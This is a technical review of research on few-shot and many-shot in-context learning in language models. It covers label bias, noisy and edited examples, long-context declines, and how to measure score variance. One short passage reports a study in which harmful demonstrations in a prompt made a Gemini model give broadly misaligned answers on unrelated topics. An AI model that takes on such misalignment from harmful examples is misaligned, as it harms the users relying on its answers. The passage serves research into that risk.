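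estimated centre = (σ² × prior centre + σ_M² × sum of the positive examples) / (σ² + n × σ_M²)

Here n is the number of positive examples, σ² is the variance within a class, and σ_M² is the variance of the class centre across training tasks. The prior has the same weight as σ²/σ_M² examples. If the centre varied little across training tasks, σ_M² is small and it takes many examples to outweigh the prior.

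In this example, σ² = 1 and σ_M² = 0.05, so the prior carries as much weight as 20 examples per class. In training, positive texts were centred on 1 and negative texts on −1. The prompt swaps these centres, so the correct label for a text at −1 is "positive".

| Examples per class | Estimated centre of the positive class | Probability of "positive" for a text at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 13% |
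| 5 | 0.6 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 60 | −0.5 | 73% |
| 180 | −0.8 | 83% |

The learner's answer switches at 20 examples per class, but its confidence keeps changing long afterwards. A test that recorded only accuracy would show only the sudden switch.

He and colleagues trained a small transformer on data of this kind, with a weak prior equivalent to only one example per class. When the prompt contradicted the training data, the model at first did worse than with matching examples, but reached about 87% accuracy by 20 examples. The theory assumes that the learner treats the prompt as reliable and gives each example full weight, so it does not predict the lasting gap that Kossen's team found.

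### Too many examples with one label

The same theory gives a formula for the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3:

odds of "positive" = evidence from the text × (positive examples + 1) / (negative examples + 1)

The effect of increasing k depends on whether the imbalance is a fixed share of the examples or a fixed number of extra examples. Suppose the learner already knows that the centres are at 1 and −1 and the variance is 1. With balanced examples, it classifies 84% of negative texts correctly. The table shows its accuracy on negative texts when the prompt contains more positive than negative examples.

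| Examples in the prompt | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% are positive | 58% | 48% | 46% |
| Eight more positive than negative | 58% | 82% | 84% |

If every example is positive, the ratio is k + 1, so the pull towards "positive" grows without limit as k increases. This is relevant to results for prompts with only one label, such as de Wynter's.

There is less evidence from real language models. He and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B prompts of 50 film reviews and raised the share of positive ones from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Accuracy rose on positive reviews and fell on negative ones, as the formula predicts. But they kept k at 50, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias gets stronger or weaker in longer prompts.

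A bias toward the majority label can help. If nine in ten customer messages are complaints, a model that learns this from the prompt will classify new messages better. The bias does harm when the mix of labels in the prompt differs from the mix in the test cases.

Training can even reverse the bias. In one variation, He and colleagues trained their small transformer only on prompts in which exactly half the labels, including the one to be predicted, were positive. When they then labelled every example positive, the model nearly always answered "negative", which brought the labels closer to an even split. Ordinary training text has no such fixed proportion, and the researchers note that their setup differs from how language models learn.

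### A fixed share of wrong labels or a fixed number?

Labelling mistakes can lower accuracy on one class but not the other. Suppose there are 100 examples, half of them truly positive, with the same centres and variance as before and enough data for the prior not to matter. If 20 of the positive examples are mislabelled as negative, the learner places the negative centre too close to the positive one and overestimates how common negative texts are. Its accuracy falls from 84% to 55% on positive texts and rises to 97% on negative texts.

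If 20 negative examples are mislabelled as well, the errors balance and accuracy returns to 84% for both classes, even though twice as many examples now have wrong labels. Only the model's confidence falls, with the probability of the right answer for a typical positive text dropping from 88% to 60%. So a study that adds errors evenly to both classes and reports only accuracy may find that a model is very robust to noise.

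He and colleagues found the one-sided effect in Pythia and Llama-2 with 50 examples. The models did better on positive reviews when more of the positive examples were labelled correctly. The researchers' written theory is less reliable here because they define the errors as negative texts labelled positive, which by their own formula would raise accuracy on positive texts. In the experiments, they instead mislabelled positive reviews, as in the case above, and the stated conclusion holds for that kind of error.

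Whether added examples help depends on what fraction of them are mislabelled. The learner described earlier compares sorting by sentiment with the rule that labels have nothing to do with the text. With 4 wrong labels among 10 examples, the odds are 43 to 1 in favour of sentiment. With 40 wrong among 100, they are 47 to 1 against it. If the 90 extra examples were all correct, the odds would favour sentiment more strongly than they did with 10. For this learner, adding examples of the same quality helps if fewer than 34% of the labels are wrong and does harm if more are.

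The best evidence on what happens when a fixed share of examples is wrong comes from tasks where the model writes an answer. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in a pool of examples, then used examples from that pool to prompt Llama-2-7B. The wrong answers were either irrelevant ones taken from a different task or related ones that GPT-4 wrote, which were plausible but false. When an example gave "Earth" as the smallest unit of an organ, the model also answered "Earth" to a similar question about living things.

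The table averages their results for randomly chosen examples over four question-answering datasets. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly.

| Wrong answers in the pool | 2 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 41.6% |
| 20%, related | 33.3% | 37.7% |
| 40%, related | 30.1% | 30.7% |
| 60%, related | 27.5% | 23.2% |
| 20%, irrelevant | 31.3% | 31.6% |
| 40%, irrelevant | 25.6% | 17.7% |
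| 60%, irrelevant | 19.8% | 7.4% |

Gao and colleagues' results show that eight examples do worse than two when many of the answers are wrong, but they don't support the paper's broader claim that this generally happens with noisy answers. When 20% of the answers were wrong but related, going from two examples to eight still added over 4 points. When 20% were irrelevant, it made no difference on average. It takes more errors for extra examples to hurt when the wrong answers are related, probably because they still show the model that the answer should come from the passage or fit the question. The drop was steepest on SCIQ, a set of science questions with a supporting passage, where accuracy with 60% irrelevant answers fell from 40.4% with two examples to 12.3% with eight.

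Chance explains part of the pattern. When 60% of the pool is wrong, 16% of two-example prompts contain no wrong answers, but fewer than one in a thousand eight-example prompts do. A short prompt can therefore avoid wrong answers by luck, while a longer one nearly always reflects the pool's mixture. Averages over many prompts hide this difference, which matters to a user who has to pick one prompt.

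None of these experiments adds correct examples while keeping the number of mislabelled ones fixed, so they don't test the plausible prediction that correct examples dilute a few mistakes. If models discount earlier examples, a mistake near the end of the prompt could keep much of its influence despite the added correct examples.

### Cleaning up the examples

Label errors can be more harmful when the examples are chosen to resemble the test case. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-2.7B on film reviews and news stories, and found that wrong labels hardly affected performance when the examples were random but seriously reduced it when they were the most similar ones available. This is consistent with the model copying labels from close matches. The finding that classification is robust to label noise may therefore hold only for randomly chosen examples.

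Their remedy, Local Perplexity Ranking, looks for suspicious answers without knowing the right ones. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text, and works in three steps:

1. For each chosen example, it finds the four most similar examples in the pool.
2. It ranks all five by perplexity. Similar questions should be about equally hard, so an unusually high value suggests a wrong answer.
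3. If the chosen example falls in the higher half, the method replaces it with the most similar example from the lower half.

When 60% of the similar examples on SCIQ had irrelevant answers, cleaning the examples raised accuracy from 29.3% to 48.1%. Cleaning depends on most of the neighbours being correct, so its average benefit for similar examples shrank from about 10 points at 60% noise to less than one point at 90%. Using fewer examples can work better than cleaning more of them. With eight random examples, cleaning raised accuracy on SCIQ from 12.3% to 26.5%, but two uncleaned examples achieved 40.4%.

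A different approach is to train on the examples before answering. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the internal vectors that a transformer computes from its examples, without changing the model's weights. When training on one example, the method hides that example's vectors so that the model cannot look up the answer. In tests that replaced up to 75% of correct multiple-choice answers with wrong ones, the method did better than ordinary in-context learning at every rate tested.

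However, one of the two benchmarks, a collection of 26 language tasks, shows little about the effect of noise. Correct examples raised GPT-2's accuracy on it only from 34.9% to 35.6%, so there was almost no benefit for wrong answers to remove. On the other benchmark, the MMLU exam questions, examples helped Llama-3.2-3B more, raising its accuracy from 35.8% to 41.2%. The researchers varied the number of examples and the error rate in separate tests, so it isn't clear how the two interact.

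### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples can mislead a model even when their labels are right. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the texts of examples and updated the labels wherever the right answer changed. One review began "I can say" and went on to call a film wonderful. They changed the opening to "I can't say" and the label from "positive" to "negative". They edited 25% to 100% of the examples and left the test cases unchanged.

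Editing all 32 film reviews in the prompt lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 96.4% to 56.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Replacing reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less, so the damage from the edited reviews can't be explained only by the space they took up in the prompt.

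Qiu and colleagues explain this as a shift in the evidence in the prompt. Put more simply, the edits create a spurious cue. Words of praise in the edited reviews often go with the label "negative", so the labels look almost swapped to a model that gives too little weight to the "not". This would also reconcile two findings about model size that seem to conflict. Large models follow swapped labels more readily than small ones, but they can also distinguish swapped labels from labels that only look swapped.

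The researchers added distracting facts to logic puzzles and shuffled the premises, but kept the answers and worked reasoning the same. Each prompt had eight examples. These results are for the hardest puzzles.

| Model | No examples | None edited | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
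| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The losses are much smaller than for the film reviews, perhaps because the edits don't reverse anything. Most of the models still did better with edited examples than with none. For Llama-3.1-8B, the edits eliminated an already small benefit, and Gemma-4-31B did better with no examples than with either kind.

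The third test gave Llama-2 models prompts of 16 examples, with irrelevant numbers added to the arithmetic problems. On complex problems, only the 7-billion-parameter version clearly got worse. On simple ones, the 70-billion-parameter version did too, so larger size did not reliably prevent the decline.

Each task used a fixed number of examples, but the film review results suggest what extra examples might do. Llama-2-7B scored 56.9% when all 32 reviews were edited, 72.9% when four were unedited, 88.2% with eight unedited and 94.7% with sixteen. A handful of unedited reviews therefore restored most of the lost accuracy. We can't tell from this experiment whether the improvement depends on the number of unedited reviews or their share, because both rose together. Comparing four unedited reviews among 32 with four among 128 would separate the two.

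The position of the edited reviews also mattered, but its effect differed between models. Llama-2-7B did worst when most of them came last. Qiu and colleagues conclude that smaller models are especially sensitive to examples near the question, but their other results do not fit this. With 24 edited reviews, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.4% when these came first and 97.1% when they came last. Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest of the three models, also did worse when they came first (89.8%) than when they came last (95.4%).

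### Harmful examples and unrelated questions

Examples of bad behaviour on one narrow topic can change a model's answers on other topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied whether the prompt presented the same harmful answers as demonstrations, evidence, the assistant's earlier replies or tool output. In a susceptible Gemini model, presenting them as demonstrations raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers by 30 to 32 percentage points.

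The increase persisted on new questions and with four different prompt templates, but its size depended strongly on the model. Harmful content was necessary but not sufficient for the effect. These figures come from comparing ways of presenting the same material, so they don't measure the effect of shot count. In general, though, unwanted examples can gain influence as their number grows, just as useful ones do.

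## When do extra examples lower accuracy?

Adding correct examples usually raises accuracy or leaves it about the same, but sometimes accuracy peaks and then falls. Bertsch and colleagues saw steady gains on classification with up to about 2,000 examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), however, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512.

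Extra examples could lower accuracy for at least three reasons. Each one makes the prompt longer, adds content that may point to a wrong answer, and can change the form of the model's output. Because these changes can happen together, a plot of accuracy against the number of examples cannot show which of them caused a decline.

### From zero examples to one

Some of the sharpest drops in accuracy come with the first example, when the prompt is still short. In *Delta-KNN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B detect Alzheimer's disease from people's spoken descriptions of a picture, using 0 to 12 examples. With most ways of choosing examples, accuracy fell sharply from zero examples to one, and it peaked at four.

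They attribute the drop to one-sided labels, since a single example must show either a patient or a healthy person. According to the formula for majority-label bias in the previous section, one "patient" example doubles the odds of "patient", and adding one healthy example restores the balance. The model already favoured "patient" without examples, recognising every patient but only 15% of the healthy speakers on one test set. With four random examples, two of each kind, it recognised 93% of the patients and 58% of the healthy speakers.

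Prompt length is unlikely to have caused this drop, because Li and colleagues' selection method avoided it. For every pair of training cases, the method measures how much showing one case raises the model's probability of the right answer for the other. For a new speaker, it finds the most similar training cases and picks the single example that helped most on those cases, on average. A helpful example is about as long as a harmful one, so the difference must come from the content.

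*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) also rules out formatting errors. It gave five small models up to 15 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the probabilities of the allowed labels so that the models could not give an invalid answer. Phi-4-mini still collapsed to a single label on MNLI when it had one example. It did no better with three examples, one per label, so balanced labels are not always enough to fix the problem.

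Phi-4-mini's results remained poor up to five examples and varied widely at eight. With 15 examples, its F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and here counts every label equally) reached 0.81, compared with 0.51 without examples. Someone who tested only up to five examples would have concluded that examples make this model perform worse.

The label of the single example also mattered. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B would have had to change 14% of its predictions on MNLI to match the true mix of labels. One "entailment" example reduced this to 1%, while one "neutral" example raised it to 30%. Dikaios and colleagues conclude that using more than a small set of examples generally brought no further gains. But in 8 of their 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best result came from eight or more examples.

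### Over-prompting

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "over-prompting" for a decline caused by too many examples. The study tested seven models on sorting software requirements into functional ones (what a program should do) and non-functional ones (such as security or speed), using prompts with up to 160 examples.

Whether extra examples lower accuracy depends on both the model and the task. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start. When the task had 12 categories instead of two, the Llama and Gemma models declined steeply, but the GPT models did not decline significantly and DeepSeek-V3 improved between 120 and 160 examples.

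Tang and colleagues' method of choosing examples makes it hard to tell why accuracy fell. They ranked examples by word overlap with the test sentence, giving rare words more weight, so each added example tended to resemble the test sentence less than the ones before it. Accuracy may have fallen because these less similar examples weakened the effect of the earlier ones, rather than because the prompt was too long. Replacing the later examples with neutral text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

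With more than 20 examples on the two-way task, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, either labeled every requirement functional or chose labels at random. On the 12-way task, it tended to give several categories for one requirement, and its performance worsened significantly beyond 80 examples. The failure on the 12-way task is partly a change in output format, because the task allows only one category per requirement.

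### Tasks that need close matches and tasks that do not

Longer prompts may also affect tasks differently depending on how the model uses the examples. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, measured this by removing either the tenth of the examples most similar to the test case or the tenth least similar:

sample learning ratio = average over prompt lengths of (score without the least similar tenth / score without the most similar tenth)

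If a model depends on close matches, removing them lowers its score and raises the ratio above 1. Classification tasks had high ratios, and Zou and colleagues call them similar-sample tasks. On two of these, using only the most similar tenth of the examples eventually worked about as well as using the full prompt. Mathematics, summarising and most of the logic puzzles had ratios close to 1, and the researchers call them all-sample tasks.

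The paper's benchmark, ManyICLBench, tests both kinds with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The table gives average scores for four of the 12 models, all from 2024.

| Tasks and model | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-sample, Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Similar-sample, Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Similar-sample, Mistral Large | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
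| Similar-sample, Mistral Nemo | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| All-sample, Qwen2-72B | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| All-sample, Llama-3.1-70B | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| All-sample, Mistral Large | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| All-sample, Mistral Nemo | 38.3 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 |

The strongest models did well on similar-sample tasks up to 64,000 tokens. On all-sample tasks, Zou and colleagues report significant drops for many models at only 16,000 tokens, though these drops were moderate. Mistral Nemo scored 5 points lower than at 1,000 tokens, and two Phi-3 models scored 3 and 5 points lower. The largest drops came at 128,000 tokens, where Llama-3.1-70B lost 36 points, although Qwen2-72B lost none.

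At that length, Llama often got stuck repeating itself on mathematics problems. It also wrote long summaries when the task required one sentence, so an overlong prompt can cause format errors. Zou and colleagues suspect the model had too little training on long texts, since the long texts in its fine-tuning data averaged about 38,000 tokens.

The name "all-sample" may be misleading, however, because a ratio of 1 could mean that every example matters equally or that none of them matters. Zou and colleagues compared new examples with repeated copies of old ones and found that the new ones helped little on some all-sample tasks. Mistral Large's score on these tasks barely changed between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. If a model learns nothing from extra examples, they only make the prompt longer.

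Zou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to newer models. The closest recent evidence is *CL-bench* (2026), in which most models solved about 25 to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens but only 5 to 10% beyond 32,000. GPT-5.1 held up best, at 16.2%. But this benchmark tests learning from context in general, not from solved examples. The longer contexts also contain more to learn, so the decline doesn't show that a longer prompt makes the same task harder.

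### Does length do harm by itself?

Experiments with irrelevant filler have produced conflicting results. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. It also fell when the filler was only whitespace, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the relevant text.

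*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the masking test because masked text still takes up positions, which leaves a long gap of a kind the model wasn't trained on. In a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96 to 99% with the filler visible and 48 to 54% with it masked.

Visible filler can also lower accuracy. On the MMLU exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% when neutral text brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when whitespace did. How much a longer prompt lowers accuracy therefore depends on what fills it, so results from filler may not apply to solved examples.

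### Random text as a control

One explanation for declines is that examples distort the model's internal representation of the test case. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested this on 12 open models with two Ukrainian-language tasks, sorting news texts into seven topics and predicting the outcomes of court cases. A model represents the text it has read as a vector, h, at the position where it is about to answer. The study measures how far the examples turn this vector:

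total shift = 1 − cos(h without examples, h with examples)

If distortion causes the harm, models with a larger shift should do worse. But the prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as those without, and length alone can move the vector. Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random text of the same length, measured the shift again and subtracted it:

content shift = total shift − shift with random text

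Among the ten models that gave usable answers, the total shift in a model's representations on the news task had a correlation of only 0.20 with its gain in accuracy from examples, while the shift caused by the examples' content had a rank correlation of 0.65. Models with larger content shifts tended to gain more, the opposite of what the distortion explanation predicts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the largest decline, random text produced 79% of the total shift.

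These results count against the simple distortion explanation, although leaving out one model lowers the correlation from 0.65 to 0.50. They are much less informative about why accuracy falls, because it hardly fell. Llama-3.3-70B lost 2.5 points on news (about five test items) and 1.0 on court cases (about two), and Qwen3-14B lost 0.5 on court cases (about one). None of these declines is statistically significant. The study also compares only prompts with and without examples, so it doesn't show what happens as the number of examples grows.

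Ovcharov measured how much the random text shifted the models' representations, but reported no accuracy scores with it. The control therefore separates the effects of length and content on representations, but not on accuracy. By the paper's own figures, length accounts for more than 40% of the shift in only three of the 12 models, and its share is as low as 11%. The paper's summary overstates this share as 40 to 79%.

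Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from learning the output format. Without examples, Mistral-7B scored 6.9% on news, about half the accuracy of random guessing among seven topics, so many of its answers were probably unusable. It gained 47.5 points from examples, more than any other model.

Ovcharov also stopped the final position in Llama-3.3-70B from attending to the examples. Accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% without examples, and Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples hurts this model while their length helps. But the model answered only two more of the 204 questions correctly than it did without examples. The words of the test question could still attend to the examples, so some of the examples' content could have reached the answer. The masking may also have had side effects like those that *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* describes.

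### Answering an example instead of the question

In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a far larger drop in accuracy. They gave Ministral-3-8B competition mathematics problems from MATH500, along with correct worked solutions to other problems. Some prompts had three random examples. Others had examples similar to the test problem, drawn from problems the model had solved on some attempts but not all. The solutions to these harder problems were much longer.

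| Examples | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Responses that wrongly gave an example's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 87.5% | Not applicable |
| 3 random | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 similar | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |
| 1 similar | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that excessive length contributed to the drop, because accuracy recovered to 68.5% when they shortened the prompt. But they shortened it by removing two of the three examples, which also changed the content, and accuracy was still 19 points below the score without examples.

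The last column shows that in 64.3% of responses, the model gave the answer to one of the examples instead of the test problem. If it had solved those test problems at its usual rate of 87.5%, its accuracy would have been 56 points higher, which accounts for most of the 61-point loss. In the remaining responses, it was right about 74% of the time. A clearer boundary between the examples and the test problem might have prevented much of the loss, but the researchers did not test one.

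The fall to 26.5% occurred with one model on one task. Replacing random examples with similar ones had much smaller effects in the three other settings tested. Gemma-4-E4B went from 77.9% to 74.1% on the same mathematics task and from 34.6% to 37.4% on following instructions. Qwen3-8B went from 46.1% to 44.0% on finding a name in a list.

On mathematics, three random examples raised Gemma's accuracy by 10 points but lowered Ministral's by 19. Gemma often failed to put its answer in the required box. When another model extracted the answers, Gemma's score without examples rose from 67.7% to 91.1%, so much of its apparent gain from examples may have come from formatting.

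Zhang and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of length by repeating one very relevant example, a reworded version of the test problem with its solution. The first few copies raised accuracy, but with more copies it eventually fell below the level without examples. They conclude that length alone can cause a decline. However, they had removed duplicates with the same final answer as the test problem, so copying the example's answer would usually have been wrong. Each extra copy may have made this mistake more likely.

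Length is not the main cause in every case. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model lost accuracy on graduate-level science questions with every added example. Accuracy fell most when the examples were bare questions and answers, the shortest of the three styles tested.

### Where a decline is likely

Accuracy is more likely to decline once extra examples add little new information, because there are no further gains to offset their negative effects. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, two-way classification levelled off at about 16 to 32 examples, while classification into more categories was still improving at 128. The point where gains run out also varies between models. In *AdapShot*, Qwen2.5-7B performed best with 256 to 512 examples on most tasks, so a peak at 20 for one model doesn't justify limiting another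 to 20.

Very short prompts can lower accuracy if they leave out some of the labels, although adding a few balanced examples often fixes this. Misleading content can also lower accuracy, even if the number of examples stays the same, as with Qiu and colleagues' edited film reviews. Worked solutions are risky too, since *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports erratic results with them.

Prompts that nearly fill the context window can also lower accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large collapsed at 128,000 tokens, which shows that a model may accept a prompt of that length without being able to use it well. Qwen2-72B did not collapse, so the advertised window size is a poor guide to how many examples a model can handle.

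## How should the effect of the number of examples be measured?

Measured sensitivity can fall as a prompt gets longer even if the model becomes no steadier. For sensitivity to the choice of examples, one reason is that larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more, so the prompts being compared differ less. Two random sets of k examples from a pool of N share a fraction k/N of their examples on average. Bertsch and colleagues had a pool of 5,452 examples for TREC, a task of sorting questions by type. Two random sets of 10 from that pool would share almost no examples, but two sets of 2,000 would share about 37%.

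The size of this effect is easy to work out if accuracy depends on a simple average over the examples. The spread between sets is then proportional to

√(1/k) × √((N − k)/(N − 1))

The first factor is the real benefit of averaging over more examples, and the second comes from the overlap between sets. Overlap lowers the spread by 20% for sets of 2,000 TREC examples and by 68% for sets of 4,900. At k = N, every set contains the same examples. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one test with 100 examples per prompt and a pool of exactly 100, where prompts without repeats can differ only in order. Sets with no examples in common avoid the problem but need a large pool, and TREC has enough examples for only two such sets of 2,000.

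High accuracy also leaves less room for answers to change. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) altered test inputs and measured how often a model's predictions differed from its most common one. Across models and prompts, this sensitivity correlated with accuracy at −0.88 when the models sampled their answers at random, and at −0.55 when they always chose the most probable word.

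One way to allow for accuracy is to compare the number of flips, meaning test cases that switch between right and wrong when the examples are reordered, with the number expected by chance. If two orders each have accuracy a and their errors are unrelated, they differ in correctness on a share 2a(1 − a) of the test cases, which is 42% at an accuracy of 70% and 18% at 90%. Suppose extra examples raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, and the share of cases that flip falls from 21% to 9%. The share has more than halved, but it is half the share expected by chance at both accuracies.

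### Missing labels and unreadable answers

The mix of labels and the form of the answers can also change with k. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on AG News, which has four categories, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples. Prompts with up to three examples had to leave out at least one category, and only the eight-example prompts could show all four equally often. The examples were also sorted by category.

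Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.907 without examples, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples disrupt the model's usual way of classifying, and that more examples partly restore it. A simpler possible explanation is that some categories had no examples. Dwivedi and Soni could have tested this with several balanced sets of four examples.

Their first results for this model looked much worse because the program that read its answers often failed to find a category.

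| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the first program could not read | 19.5% | 40.0% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| F1 with the first program | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
| F1 with the corrected program | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

With five examples, the reading error lowered the F1 score by 0.53, about twice the largest drop that the examples themselves appear to have caused. Dwivedi and Soni recommend reporting the share of unreadable answers next to every score.

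But their correction may be incomplete. They limited answers to 20 tokens, and in the wordy answer they present as typical, the category appears only after that point. The corrected program uses the first category name it finds, which in a wordy answer could be an ordinary use of "world" or "business". Some unreadable answers may therefore now count as wrong classifications. It is also unclear why the first program failed, because the version printed in the paper would have found the category in the typical answer.

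### How precise is a score?

A test with a limited number of items gives only an estimate of accuracy. For accuracy p on N items, the standard error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

At 90% accuracy on 250 items, the number Bertsch and colleagues used, this is 1.9 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.7 points either way. More items make it narrower, but they do not remove the error that comes from testing only a few prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the error into parts. For a single model with fixed settings, leaving out some smaller terms, the formula is

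variance of average accuracy = V₁/N + V₂/P + V₃/(N × P) + V₄/(N × P × R)

P is the number of prompts and R is the number of times each question is repeated with each prompt. V₁ is the variance between easy and hard questions, V₂ the variance between generally good and bad prompts, V₃ the variance from prompts that suit some questions and not others, and V₄ the variance from random decoding. Only adding prompts can reduce the second term.

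In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety application, most of the extra variance came from the choice of the models that judged the answers, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%, so the gap doesn't show how much results vary with the prompt.

When every order of the examples is tested on the same items, a hard set of items lowers all the scores together. The spread between orders therefore does not include V₁. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that repeated runs on the same items hide this part of the error completely. Whether it matters depends on which accuracy is being estimated. The US standards institute NIST, in its *New Report* (2026), distinguishes accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on all items of that kind. The second needs a wider margin of error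 because it has to allow for the choice of items.

V₃ does not cancel out in the same way. If 10% of test cases switch between right and wrong from one order to another, the earlier formula for independent switches gives an expected spread of 1.4 points on 250 test cases and 0.7 points on 1,000. A study with a larger test set would therefore report a lower order sensitivity for the same model. Only a spread larger than the formula predicts is evidence that some orders are better or worse on test cases in general.

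Testing each shot count on the same items also makes comparisons between them more precise. If 10% of 250 items switch between right and wrong when the prompt grows, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 2.0 points. With two separate sets of 250 items and an accuracy near 90%, it would be about 2.7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating differences question by question, and using a clustered standard error when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage.

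The spread is hard to estimate from a few runs. If scores are normally distributed and five runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.6 to 2.9 points. If extra examples halved the standard deviation across example orders, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the change about 21% of the time with five orders at each shot count, and about 84% of the time with 20.

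### What random decoding adds

Many models generate each word partly at random, which adds to the spread in results between example orders and may account for some of the spread in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. The experimenter can estimate the variance from this randomness by running the same order several times, then subtract it from the variance between orders.

Wang estimates the variation caused by random decoding by measuring how much the answers to each question vary between runs, then averaging over questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate is about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate based on total scores. The method works because random decoding affects each question separately. It would miss much of the effect of example order, since a bad order can push many answers towards the same label at once.

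Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose the most probable word every time, but it does not remove all variation in scores. Messing cites an experiment in which accuracy still had a standard deviation of up to nine points because of the computing infrastructure. Dwivedi and Soni nevertheless treat their scores at temperature zero as exact. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance, and recommends averaging over repeated answers or using the model's probabilities.

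### Adding one example at a time

An experimenter who draws new examples at each shot count cannot tell whether a change in accuracy comes from their number or their content. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, addressed this by building up each prompt one example at a time. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw 20 examples at random and shuffle them.
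2. Measure accuracy with the first example, then with the first two, and so on up to all 20.
3. Repeat this with 20 different shuffles of the same examples.
4. Repeat the whole process with five different draws.

The experiment used 100 sequences for each of 64 combinations of model and dataset. The eight models had 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and the tests used up to 256 items. In total, the experiment required roughly 30 million predictions.

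Earlier papers had recommended four or eight examples because accuracy seemed to level off there. Schoch and Ji's averages also show most of the improvement coming in the first eight. But in individual sequences of examples, accuracy kept changing erratically up to 20 examples, and the best result could come at any point. For nearly every model and dataset, one example could be much better or much worse than none, depending on the example.

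Some of the erratic movement is probably noise. If 10% of answers switch independently, scores on 256 items have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best of 20 independent scores would then be about 2.6 points above their average, even if the number of examples had no effect. Neighbouring prompts in a sequence share most of their examples, so the real gap may be smaller. A peak in a single sequence is still not good evidence for the best number of examples.

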